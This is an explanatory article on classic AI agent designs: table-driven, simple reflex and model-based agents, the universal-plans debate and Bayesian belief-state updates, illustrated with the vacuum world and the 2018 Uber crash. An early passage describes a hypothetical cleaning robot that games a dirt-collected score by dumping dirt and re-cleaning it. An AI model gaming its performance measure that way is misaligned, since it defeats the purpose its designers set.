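# Reflex, model-based, goal-based, utility-based and learning agent designs

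## What an agent program is and why a lookup table will not do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives an environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Thermostats, chess programs, warehouse robots and people all fit this definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* on the idea. In its second chapter, they sort agent programs by whether they make explicit rules for acting, a model of the world, goals, or a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. A further design adds learning to any of the others. The scheme dates from 1995 and is still in use; Botti's *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) sets out five similar agent architectures.

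Calling something an agent says little about it. In *Intelligent Agents*, from the first edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) treat a clock as a degenerate agent, one that has no percepts but nearly always does the right thing. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and everything else.

A percept is what an agent's sensors deliver at one moment, such as a single camera frame. An action is what the agent's actuators do in response. The policy, which Russell and Norvig call the agent function, maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. The agent program is the code that computes this mapping, taking each new percept and returning an action. Different programs can compute the same policy, just as engineers used to look up square roots in printed tables and a calculator now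 gets the same answers from a few lines of Newton's method, which starts with a guess and keeps correcting it.

The policy and the program also differ in their inputs, since a policy takes the whole history of percepts and the program receives only the latest one. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Agents and Environments* stresses that an agent has access only to its current percepts and what it has remembered. Past percepts can therefore influence the present action only if the program keeps information about them in memory.

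The performance measure is an external standard for judging an agent's behaviour. In the third edition's version of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig apply it to the sequence of environment states rather than the agent's opinion of itself, because an agent could otherwise score perfectly by deluding itself. If a designer scores a cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it picks up, the robot's best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it again. Awarding points for a clean floor removes that incentive. A rational agent, in their sense, always takes the action with the highest expected score, given its percepts so far and any built-in knowledge.

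### The two-square vacuum world

Russell and Norvig's smallest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. Each percept gives the agent's location and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. The three actions are Left, Right and Suck. Suck cleans the current square, and clean squares stay clean. Left and Right move the agent one square, except that a move off the edge leaves it where it was. The designer knows this layout but not where the agent will start or which squares will be dirty. The performance measure adds one point per clean square at each of the 1,000 steps in the agent's lifetime.

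One very short policy for this world is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. The agent earns one point for each clean square after each action. If it starts in A with both squares dirty, it sucks (one point), moves right (one point) and sucks again, earning two points on that step and every later one. Its total over 1,000 steps is 1 + 1 + 2 × 998 = 1,998, out of a possible 2,000. If only the far square is dirty, the total is 1,999, and in all other cases it is 2,000. The average over the eight possible starting situations is 1,999.25.

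The third edition states that no other agent can expect to do better under these rules, and leaves the proof, which is not hard, as an exercise. When the current square is dirty, cleaning it at once earns a point that any delay would forfeit. When it is clean, the only possible gain lies in the other square, and moving there carries no penalty. That last step would fail if the scoring penalized each movement, because the agent keeps moving between two clean squares until its time runs out.

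### The table-driven agent

The most direct way to turn a policy into a program is to write it down as a table. The table-driven agent appends each new percept to a list of all the percepts it has received, finds the table row that matches the whole list, and returns the action in that row. For the vacuum world, the table begins with four rows for the first percept, which give Right for a clean A, Left for a clean B, and Suck for a dirty A or a dirty B. It then has sixteen rows for the possible pairs of percepts, sixty-four for the triples, and so on.

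The size follows from counting the rows. Let |P| be the number of possible percepts and T the number of percepts the agent will receive in its lifetime. There are |P| sequences of length one, |P|² of length two and |P|ᵗ of length t, and the table needs a row for each of them:

Σ |P|ᵗ, for t = 1 to T, which equals (|P|ᵀ⁺¹ − |P|) / (|P| − 1)

With four percepts, a lookup table needs 1,398,100 rows for a lifetime of ten steps and about 10⁶⁰² for the full 1,000 steps, even though the policy fits in one sentence. By comparison, physicists put the number of atoms in the observable universe below 10⁸⁰.

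For chess, the third edition gives a table of at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries. The first edition had 35¹⁰⁰, which comes to roughly 10¹⁵⁴. The other running example is an automated taxi, and there the numbers stop meaning much. Russell and Norvig assume a single camera that delivers 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels with 24 bits of colour, or about 27 megabytes a second. An hour of that is nearly 8 × 10¹¹ bits, and the number of different hours of video the camera could record is 2 raised to that power. They put the table for an hour's driving at more than 10 to the power of 250 billion entries. (Multiplying out their own camera figures gives an exponent nearer 240 billion, which helps nobody.)

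The obvious objection to the table is its size, but the two editions list others. Both say that no designer would have time to write the entries and that no agent could learn them all from experience. The 1995 edition adds that the agent would lack autonomy: because every action comes from built-in knowledge, it could not cope with an unexpected change in the environment. This is fair, but it applies equally to a short list of hand-written rules. The third edition replaces this objection with a more interesting one, that the designer has no guidance about how to fill in the table even when it is small enough to build.

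An exercise in the 1995 edition uses a different vacuum world, in which the agent has a touch sensor, a dirt sensor and a sensor that detects its home square. The room is a two-by-two grid with at most two dirty squares, and the agent can always finish in nine actions or fewer. Three on-off sensors give eight possible percepts, so the table has 8 + 8² + … + 8⁹ = 153,391,688 rows. Russell and Norvig observe that a well-planned agent never bumps into a wall and can tell from its own movements when it has returned home. It therefore needs only the dirt sensor, which reduces the table to 1,022 rows.

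The table could shrink much further. There are only eleven ways to place at most two patches of dirt on four squares. Once the designer fixes the agent's choices, each of these eleven rooms produces a single run of at most nine percepts, so the agent will consult at most 99 rows. But to find those rows, the designer must work out where each action takes the agent and what it will perceive there, and to fill them in well, the designer must compare the scores of different routes. Both tasks require knowledge of the room and the performance measure, which the table can't hold.

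### What the other designs compress

Despite all this, an agent that only looks up its actions is rational by definition if every row of its table is filled in correctly. The other designs can all be read as ways of getting the same actions, or nearly the same, from a much smaller program.

The vacuum policy shows the simplest way to shrink the table. Its action depends only on the latest percept, so the rows for longer histories just repeat the four rows for single percepts. Because a dirty square calls for Suck in either location, those four rows reduce to three rules. Russell and Norvig introduce condition–action rules this way, as summaries of portions of the table. An agent with internal state keeps a summary of its history instead of the full list. Goal-based and utility-based programs store the information needed to work out an action when one is required, instead of storing an action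 for each history.

This would not work for an arbitrary table. A machine with n bits of storage can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs. The ten-step vacuum table has 1,398,100 rows with three possible actions in each, so it can be filled in 3 to the power of 1,398,100 ways, and telling those apart takes about 2.2 million bits. Nearly all of those policies therefore have no program much shorter than the table. The useful policies have much shorter programs because their world is regular. Squares stay where they are, and dirt in A calls for the same response on step 900 as on step 3. Each agent design relies on a particular kind of regularity and tends to fail where that regularity does not hold.

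It also follows that the more elaborate designs cannot produce any behaviour that the table could not. Michael Wooldridge makes part of this point in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter on agent architectures. He defines a "standard agent" as any function from histories to actions, and states without proof that every agent with internal state has a standard agent that behaves identically. Purely reactive agents, which respond only to the present, are a narrower class. Each has a standard equivalent, but not every standard agent has a purely reactive equivalent. The remaining designs differ in how much storage and computation they use, how easily someone can change them, and what someone has to supply before they will run.

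| Design | What it makes explicit | What it must be given |
|---|---|---|
| Table-driven | The policy, row by row | The right action for every percept sequence |
| Simple reflex | Condition–action rules | The rules, and a way to recognise their conditions in a percept |
| Model-based reflex | Internal state and a world model | The world model, and rules that apply to the internal state |
| Goal-based | Goals, and the predicted results of actions | A world model, a goal, and a method of search or planning |
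| Utility-based | A utility function that ranks outcomes | A world model, with probabilities where outcomes are uncertain, and the utility function |
| Learning | The parts that assess and change the program | A starting program of any kind above, and a fixed performance standard |

### Where the list came from

The 1995 chapter describes four designs: simple reflex agents, "agents that keep track of the world", goal-based agents and utility-based agents. It mentions learning only in passing, mostly in connection with autonomy. By the third edition, the second design is called the "model-based reflex agent" and the chapter has a section on learning agents. The chapter still lists four basic kinds, and the new section explains how to convert any of them into a learning agent. People who speak of five designs are counting learning as a fifth, though it can be added to any of the other four.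 This does little harm unless they take the learning agent to be the most advanced of the five.

Most of the designs are older than Russell and Norvig's textbook. In their historical notes, they connect reflex agents with behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who tried to reduce an organism's psychology to a mapping from stimulus to response. Internal state was added when psychology moved to functionalism, partly under the influence of the computer. They trace the goal-based view back to Aristotle's account of practical reasoning, and name Shakey, a robot from around 1970, as the first logical machine to embody it. They credit Judea Pearl's 1988 text on probabilistic reasoning with doing the most to bring about the field's shift to utility-based agents in the 1990s.

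Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson arranged agents in a series in their 1987 textbook, *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the contents list on ProofWiki, the last chapter proceeds from tropistic agents to hysteretic, knowledge-level, stepped knowledge-level and finally deliberate agents. "Tropistic" means much the same as "simple reflex", and *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) gives the two as synonyms. Hysteretic agents have internal state, and their name comes from hysteresis, the dependence of a system on its own past. Wooldridge, who bases his account of deliberate agents on that chapter, describes them as programs whose internal state is a database of logical formulas. Such a program chooses an action by trying to prove from the database that the action is the one to take. Like Russell and Norvig's series, this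 one starts with simple reflex agents, but it then moves towards logic and has no utility-based agent.

In *Agent Design Space*, Poole and Mackworth describe an agent by its position on ten dimensions rather than its place in a series. Several dimensions correspond to steps in Russell and Norvig's list: how far ahead the agent plans, if at all, whether it can observe the full state of the world, whether it has goals or richer preferences, and whether its knowledge is given or learned. Others have no counterpart there, such as whether the agent is built from modules, whether it takes its own limited computing time into account, and whether it reasons about other agents. Combining the values they list in every possible way gives 6,912 kinds of agent. Poole and Mackworth warn that the dimensions interact, so a designer cannot settle them one at a time. An introductory course could reasonably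 prefer a simpler list of four.

Poole and Mackworth's dimensions separate some things that the list groups together. One dimension, interactivity, is about when an agent reasons. An agent may do all of its reasoning offline, before it has to act, and then do little more at each step than look up an action in a table. If the offline reasoning weighed probabilities and utilities over a long horizon, their scheme still includes that in the agent's description, whereas someone who inspected only the running program would find a table and have to classify it with the simplest agents.

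## Simple reflex agents and condition–action rules

A simple reflex agent chooses each action from its latest percept and ignores all earlier percepts. The third edition's chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, gives a general program for such agents. The program first interprets the percept, turning raw sensor readings into a short description of the situation. It then searches a list of condition–action rules in order and returns the action of the first rule whose condition matches the description.

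In the automated taxi, most of the work is in the interpreting. A single camera frame is about 900,000 bytes, and the program has to get from those bytes to "the car in front is braking" before a rule about braking is any use. The vacuum cleaner's percepts arrive ready to use, so its whole program is three lines:

1. If the square is dirty, suck.
2. Otherwise, if the location is A, move right.
3. Otherwise, if the location is B, move left.

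The order matters because, with the second line at the top, the agent would leave a dirty A without cleaning it. Russell and Norvig add that "rules" and "matching" are only a way of describing the program, which could equally be a few logic gates. With one wire for dirt and another for location, this agent needs two AND gates and two inverters.

The program is so short because it ignores history. There are 4ᵀ possible sequences of T percepts, more than a million when T is 10, but the program only has to distinguish the four possible current percepts.

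### When the latest percept is enough

Russell and Norvig say that this design works only if the current percept determines the correct action, "that is, only if the environment is fully observable". Their vacuum example shows that full observability is the stricter condition. The agent cannot see the other square, so its environment is not fully observable, but its three-line program is still rational. The design requires only that situations that look the same to the agent call for the same action. When the agent is in square A and A is clean, moving right is the best choice whether or not B is dirty, because there is no penalty for moving.

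If the agent loses one point per move, the three-line program no longer performs best. An agent in a clean square A should go to B if it has not been there and stay in A if it has already cleaned B, but its percept is the same in both cases. Starting in A with both squares dirty, the three-line program never stops moving and scores 1,000 over its 1,000 steps. An agent that remembered cleaning both squares and then stopped would score 1,997.

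The taxi has a similar problem with brake lights. If the car in front has a centrally mounted brake light, one video frame shows whether it is braking. On older cars, the arrangement of tail lights, brake lights and turn signals varies, so a single frame may not show whether the car is braking. A reflex taxi behind such a car would either brake constantly or never brake.

### The missing sensor and the coin flip

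If the vacuum cleaner loses its location sensor, it can detect only dirt. The percept "dirty" still calls for Suck, but the designer has to pick one action for "clean". If that action is to move left, an agent that starts in A pushes against the wall forever and never reaches B, and moving right causes the same problem for an agent that starts in B. Russell and Norvig observe that simple reflex agents often cannot avoid such loops when they see only part of their environment.

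A coin gets the agent out. Whenever it perceives a clean square, it picks left or right at random, and one of the two takes it to the other square. Let E be the average number of steps this takes. The agent always spends one step. Half the time it has then arrived, and half the time it is back where it began, with E steps still to go on average:

E = 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × E, which gives E = 2

One bit of memory does better. An agent that remembers its last move can alternate, going left at the first clean percept and right at the next. It reaches the other square in one step from B and two from A, an average of 1.5, and it never needs more than two. The coin has no such limit, though the chance of still being stuck after ten flips is only 1 in 1,024. Under the original scoring, with no charge for moving, the averages over the eight possible starting situations are as follows:

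| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Location and dirt sensors, three-line program | 1,999.25 |
| Dirt sensor only, always left when clean | 1,749.6 |
| Dirt sensor only, coin flip when clean | 1,998.75 |
| Dirt sensor and one remembered bit, alternating when clean | 1,999 |

Flipping a coin does well on these figures mostly because the world is so small. In a corridor of n squares, an agent that flips a coin at every step takes an average of n(n − 1) steps to get from one end to the other. That is 2 steps for two squares, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. In a ten-square corridor, an agent that can count goes left nine times, which guarantees that it reaches the left end, and then right nine times. It visits every square within 18 moves, wherever it starts.

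Russell and Norvig say that randomising is usually not rational when the agent is alone in its environment, and there is a short argument for this. Imagine writing down all the coin flips in advance. Each possible list of flips gives a fixed sequence of choices with its own expected score, and the coin-flipping agent's expected score is the average over all the lists. At least one list must do as well as the average, so an agent that could follow that list would have no use for the coin. Following a list means keeping one's place in it, however, and a simple reflex agent has nowhere to keep it. (Other agents change the picture, since an opponent can exploit a predictable player.)

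### The case for reflexes

Reflex agents respond quickly and have no world model that could be out of date. They are sufficient for some tasks. Alan Bundy's lecture slides, *Coping with a Changing World* (2002), give the example of a robot that sorts letters as they pass on a conveyor belt. The robot can sort each letter by looking at it, without remembering earlier ones. Some neural networks choose strong chess moves from the board alone, without searching ahead, which suggests that reflex agents can handle more tasks than one might expect.

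A designer can also change the world to suit the agent. Bundy contrasts adding two eggs to a pot of water with adding two teaspoons of salt. The eggs remain visible, so a robot can look in the pot to see whether it has finished. Salt dissolves, so the robot must keep count unless someone makes the count visible, for instance by measuring the salt into a dish beforehand. Bundy calls this externalising state, and says that where it is possible, a simple reflex agent is enough for the task. He also describes such an agent's goals as compiled into its rules, though whether that amounts to having goals is disputed.

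Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took the case for reflexes much further. Mobile robots of the time typically processed an image, updated a map, planned a route on it, and only then moved. In his 1986 paper "A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot", Brooks instead divided control into layers by behaviour. The lowest layer steered the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third picked out distant places and steered towards them. Higher layers could override signals in lower ones, but each layer ran continuously and had its own path from sensors to motors, so the robot could still avoid obstacles if the third layer failed.

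His essay "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) argued that a robot that can look at the world whenever it needs to has little use for a central copy of it. His laboratory applied this idea even to communication between the parts of Herbert, a robot that collected drinks cans. The part of Herbert's program that found cans drove the robot until a can was in front of its arm, but sent the arm no message. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach once they stopped turning.

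One team tried having two parts of a robot communicate through the world in this way and found it mostly unhelpful, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. This is the same problem as in the brake-light example.

Brooks's robots also fit the textbook category only loosely, because a robot that wanders has to hold a heading for a while, which takes some internal state. Brooks did not object to this. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later complaint that critics portrayed him as rejecting all representation. He wrote that he rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

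### Knowledge in a circuit

In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985), Stanley Rosenschein considered whether a machine that stores no description of the world can know anything about it. On the view then standard in AI, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence expressing that fact in a formal language, or sentences that logically imply it. Rosenschein proposed looking instead at the relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. Under the resulting definition, a machine carries the information that something is true if it is true in every world state in which the machine is in its present state. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings quote this definition in *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a section of their survey of agent research.

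They also give an example from Leslie Kaelbling, who worked with Rosenschein. A programmer states that it is raining whenever input bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet, and a compiler builds the circuit. With the first two facts alone, a wire from input to output would be enough. The third fact requires an input for sunshine and one bit of storage, so that the output stays on after the rain stops. The compiler does all the logical reasoning when it builds the circuit, so the finished machine contains no sentences about rain or wet ground.

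*The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) shows that knowledge in this sense obeys the rules of S5, a standard logic of knowledge. One of those rules is that whatever a machine knows is true. If the rain sensor can stick in the "on" position, the bit can be on when the sky is clear, so it no longer carries the information that it is raining. Whether the bit carries that information therefore depends on which world states the designer counts as possible. The machine also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including theorems that no one has proved, because those hold in all the same world states.

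The reasoning for a reflex agent can be done before the agent runs. This partly answers the complaint that the designer of a lookup table has no guidance on how to fill it in. Wooldridge and Jennings describe a companion program, GAPPS, that takes a goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and produces a circuit for choosing actions. How large such a circuit must be is a separate question, which became the subject of a public argument.

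### The dispute over universal plans

A classical planner takes a starting situation and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. If something unexpected happens partway through, the remaining actions may be useless. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Marcel Schoppers (1987) proposed giving the planner only the goal. It would work out a suitable reaction for each situation it could anticipate, and the robot would follow the part of the plan that fitted its current situation. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocked them over.

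Matthew Ginsberg replied with a counting argument in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989). He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. With n yes/no sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations. Even if the only choice in each situation is whether to act, there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible plans. Three sensors give 8 situations and 256 plans, five give 32 situations and about 4.3 billion plans, and ten give 1,024 situations and roughly 10³⁰⁸ plans.

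There are far fewer small circuits than plans. There are 16 kinds of two-input gate, and each gate input and the final output can connect to any of the g gates or n sensors, so there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ circuits with g gates. For most plans to have a circuit, g has to be large enough for this number to reach the number of plans. That takes about 60 gates for ten sensors, 31,000 for twenty, 20 million for thirty and 15 billion for forty. Ginsberg concludes that the expected circuit size is on the order of 2ⁿ, and that accepting approximately correct actions does not help, since just deciding whether to act already takes a circuit of that size.

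Ginsberg's test case was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nils Nilsson wrote a universal plan for this task, but it needed specially made sensors, such as one that detected how much of "fruitcake" the robot had already built. Ginsberg also doubted that reactions to the baby could be written out in advance. A person whose first block keeps disappearing might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it is. He did not object to planning ahead for reasonably likely events, and he thought approximate universal plans were fine for activities like walking.

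Ginsberg recognized that the counting argument seems to rule out planning as well, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He answered that people evidently do solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, which is possible because the world is fairly predictable. David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the same regularities can make reactive systems feasible. He added that counting arbitrary functions would also prove vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels.

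Chapman then built a program called Blockhead to do the fruitcake task. It copies any stack of blocks it is shown, and he demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Its decisions come from a circuit of 152 gates, which moves five markers around the scene. One marks the block to copy, for example, and another marks the top of whatever is piled on the block the robot needs next. Blockhead puts that pile on the table one block at a time, without registering which blocks are in it, so it treats almost all of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements alike.

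This is a good answer to the claim that the task needs an enormous circuit, but it is weaker support for simple reflex agents. The markers stay in place from one step to the next, which makes them internal state, and Chapman gives state as one of two reasons why Ginsberg's argument does not apply. The count of 152 gates also excludes the visual system, which read block positions directly from the simulator. Ginsberg had complained that Nilsson's sensors did the hard part, and the same complaint partly applies here, although most of Blockhead's visual operations would be useful for other tasks.

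Schoppers's reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), treats a universal plan as a store of answers worked out earlier, which takes up space but saves time when the robot has to respond. He thought both extremes undesirable, but was willing to use more space than Ginsberg was. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from those that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He believed that Chapman and Schoppers also accepted this distinction.

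Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, recalculated plan size without Ginsberg's assumption that the sensors were independent, which had made every combination of readings a possible situation. Many combinations cannot occur. For example, if one sensor reports that block 3 is on block 5, another cannot report that block 5 has nothing on it. Counting only the w states that can occur, Schoppers found that the average plan should grow in proportion to w / log w. That is still very large, since a world of N blocks has about Nᴺ states. Actual universal plans for that world grow only as N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729. Schoppers attributed the difference to variables. A rule can refer to "whatever block is on top of the one I want", and the agent identifies that block when it applies the rule, so one rule covers every such block.

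Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) wrote in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that neither side had proved its case in general. They required a universal plan to reach its goal from any situation where the goal is reachable, and asked whether such a plan could be both small and fast, meaning that its size and running time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem's description. For planning problems in general, it cannot be both unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that it does not collapse. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A huge decision tree can store the right action for every state and find it quickly, while a small program can plan from scratch at every step, carry out the first action and discard the rest of the plan.

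The small program can loop forever. Suppose a robot only has to open a door, and there is a lamp in the room. When the lamp is on, its planner might return "switch the lamp off, then open the door", and when the lamp is off, "switch the lamp on, then open the door". Either plan would work, but the robot makes a new plan after every action, so it keeps switching the lamp on and off. Jonsson and colleagues avoid this by requiring the planner to return the shortest plan. They also tried randomisation, which stops the vacuum cleaner without a location sensor from pushing against its wall forever. They proved that, for a restricted but still very hard class of problems, universal plans that make random choices can be both small and fast. When they tested a randomised planner against Graphplan, a standard deterministic one, neither was consistently faster.

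## Agents that keep internal state and a model of the world

When each move costs a point, the three-line vacuum program wastes nearly all of its moves because it cannot remember what it has cleaned. Starting in A with both squares dirty, it makes 998 moves in its 1,000 steps, and only the first of them does any good. An agent that remembers finding both squares clean makes that one move and then stays put. Averaged over the eight starting situations, the agent without memory scores 1,000.25 and the one with memory 1,998.25. (Left, Right and Suck do not include doing nothing, but sucking at a clean floor costs no points and comes to the same thing.)

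A short Scheme program, chickadee's *make-stateful-agent-program*, behaves this way. It keeps an entry for each of the two squares, and both start as "unknown". If the current square is dirty, the program sucks up the dirt. If the square is clean, the program records that. It then stops if both entries are "clean" and otherwise moves to the other square.

Russell and Norvig call the general design a model-based reflex agent. It keeps internal state that reflects parts of the world it cannot currently see, and it uses a world model to update that state.

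### The update step

In the third edition's program, the agent keeps its current description of the world, its world model, its condition–action rules and its most recent action from one step to the next. When a percept arrives, an update function uses the old description, the last action, the new percept and the model to produce a new description. The program then picks a rule that matches this description, as a simple reflex agent would, and stores the rule's action as the most recent one before returning it.

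A model-based agent needs to know its last action to update its internal state, because the same percepts can mean different things depending on what the agent has just done. Suppose a car slides to the left across a taxi's camera image. The car may be parked if the taxi has just steered right, but it is probably moving if the taxi is driving straight ahead.

Michael Hahsler's course slides, *Intelligent Agents*, summarize the design in two formulas. The agent picks an action from its percept and state, a = f(p, s), and the next state follows from the present state and the action, s′ = T(s, a). The state update leaves out the percept, but Hahsler's own example of a smart thermostat needs it there to record that someone is home when a person walks past.

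The updated state is usually a guess. In the third edition's example, a taxi stopped behind a large truck cannot see past it, so the taxi can only guess what is causing the hold-up, but it still has to act.

### Memory without a model

An agent can have memory without a model of the world. In *Agent Design Space*, Poole and Mackworth describe a thermostat that turns the heater on when the room is cold, turns it off when hot, and leaves it as it was when the room is comfortable. The thermostat must store whether it is heating, but this is not an estimate of anything in the room. The taxi with the brake-light problem needs only slightly more. If it keeps the previous camera frame, it can detect when two red lights at the edges of a vehicle come on together.

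A model lets an agent infer the present from a record of the past. In the Scheme program, the entry for A records that A was clean when the agent last looked. The program treats A as still clean, which is justified only because clean squares stay clean in this world. That assumption is implicit in the program, which never changes an entry back.

A model can also give an agent information that its sensors have not. The vacuum cleaner that lost its location sensor cannot tell at first which square it is in. After one move left, it must be in A whichever square it started from, because a move off the edge leaves it where it was. An agent whose model includes this rule can track its location from then on without perceiving it.

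### Transition models and sensor models

The third edition divides the model into knowledge of how the world changes by itself and knowledge of what the agent's actions do. For example, an overtaking car will generally be closer behind than it was a moment ago, and driving north on the freeway for five minutes usually puts the taxi about five miles further north. The lecture notes *Agents*, which follow the fourth edition, combine both kinds of knowledge in a transition model. They also include a sensor model, which describes how the state of the world shows up in the agent's percepts.

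The transition model and the sensor model can go wrong separately. Ice on the road changes what the brakes do, so the taxi needs a new transition model, while a new camera calls for a new sensor model. A sensor model describes how the state of the world affects the sensors, and the agent has to reason backwards from the sensor data to the state. For example, the model might specify that a braking car produces red lights in the camera image, but when the taxi detects red lights, it still has to infer whether the car is braking, because the driver could have just switched on the tail lights.

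Slides for a Cornell robotics course, Fast Robots, define a sensor model as the probability of each measurement given the robot's position. In their example, a smooth wall reflects an ultrasonic range finder's pulse like a mirror, so a pulse that hits the wall at an angle can give a reading longer than the true distance. The course's more recent slides, Fast Robots (2026), list causes of readings that are too short, including people near the robot whom the model leaves out. Such a reading is noise only because the state doesn't include people. If the robot tracked people as well as walls, the same reading would be evidence that someone was standing there.

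### Updating a belief state

When the agent cannot be sure of the state, it can keep a belief state, which gives a probability to each state the world may be in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, derive the update from Bayes' rule. Let b(s) be the old probability of state s, a the last action and o the new percept. The new probability of state s′ is then

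b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summing over all the old states s

The sum is a prediction. It uses the transition model to work out how likely the agent was to end up in s′, before taking the percept into account. The factor P(o | s′) comes from the sensor model and favours states that would make the percept likely. The sign ∝ means that the agent finally divides every result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. (Kaelbling and colleagues also let the percept depend on the action.)

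Suppose a clean square in the vacuum world now gets dirty with probability 0.1 on each step, and a dirty square stays dirty until the agent cleans it. The agent leaves B when it is certain that B is clean. Until it returns, it gets no percepts from B, so it can only predict B's state. If d is the probability that B is dirty, one step changes it to d + 0.1 × (1 − d). After seven steps the probability is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52, so B is slightly more likely to be dirty than clean.

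The agent now goes to look, with a dirt sensor that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the reading is "clean".

| State of B | Predicted probability | Chance of a "clean" reading | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.478 | 0.9 | 0.430 | 0.89 |
| Dirty | 0.522 | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.483, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. A "dirty" reading would have raised the probability of dirt to about 0.91. If the agent stays for another step and gets a second "clean" reading, the probability of dirt falls to about 0.03. With more "clean" readings, it levels off near 0.014, because new dirt may have fallen since the last reading.

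Failing to see something also counts as evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, where the third square is the goal and the other three look alike. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the robot stays where it is if the way is blocked. At first it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for those squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, still without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is now fairly confident that it is in square 4, at the eastern end.

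If the model is correct, the belief state contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the present state of the world. Two agents with the same belief state have no reason to act differently, even if their histories differ. Using a belief state therefore takes much less space than the lookup table, which needed a separate row for every history.

A single best guess discards too much information for this to work. The agent's best guess is "clean" both one step and six steps after it leaves B, though the probability of dirt rises from 0.10 to 0.47 in that time. In *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth observe that an agent usually cannot first choose the best model of the world and then choose the best action for that model. Which possibilities matter depends on what the agent is going to do.

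### When the model is wrong

The Scheme program assumes that clean squares stay clean. In a world where dirt returns, it cleans both squares, stops moving, and then keeps only its own square clean. The other square gets dirty after ten steps on average and stays dirty. The table gives approximate average scores over 1,000 steps when each move subtracts one point, dirt returns with probability 0.1, and the dirt sensor is always correct.

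| Agent | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| No memory, three-line program | 880 |
| Remembers clean squares and assumes they stay clean | 900 |
| Tracks the chance of dirt and visits the other square when it passes one half | 1,360 |

With the wrong model, memory barely improves the score here. If moves carried no penalty, memory would lower the score, since the agent without memory would score about 1,690 and the one that stops would still score about 900.

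A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 involved both lost state and a wrong model. A self-driving Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's recorded data that its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without earlier positions it could not work out her direction of travel, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

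The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Keeping her past positions would still have helped, and Uber later changed the software to retain objects' past positions. The software was also designed to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, and the operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

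### Errors that build up

An agent that relies on prediction alone will accumulate errors even if its model is nearly correct. Navigators call such prediction dead reckoning, and Poole and Mackworth use the term for any agent that works out its present state from an earlier state and its own actions. If a robot's wheels are 1% larger than its model assumes, its position estimate is a metre out after 100 metres and ten metres out after a kilometre. Wheel slip adds further error. The robot can use percepts to limit these errors, for example by correcting its position when it recognises a doorway. Prediction also makes the doorway easier to find, because the robot only has to look near where it expects one.

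### Three ways to represent a state

How much an agent can track depends on how it represents states. Russell and Norvig distinguish atomic, factored and structured representations, and a long drive can illustrate all three.

To choose a route across a country, the taxi may need to know only which city it is in. It can then use an atomic representation, in which each state is a label with no internal structure. The program can only check whether two labels are the same.

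Suppose the taxi must also track its fuel level, which has ten possible values, and whether the oil warning light works. With twenty cities, there are 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 combinations. An atomic representation would give them 400 unrelated labels, and the transition model would have to describe each one separately. A factored representation uses three variables, one each for city, fuel and light. A single rule can then specify that driving to the next city uses one level of fuel, whichever city the taxi is leaving. The representation can also record the city while leaving the fuel level blank.

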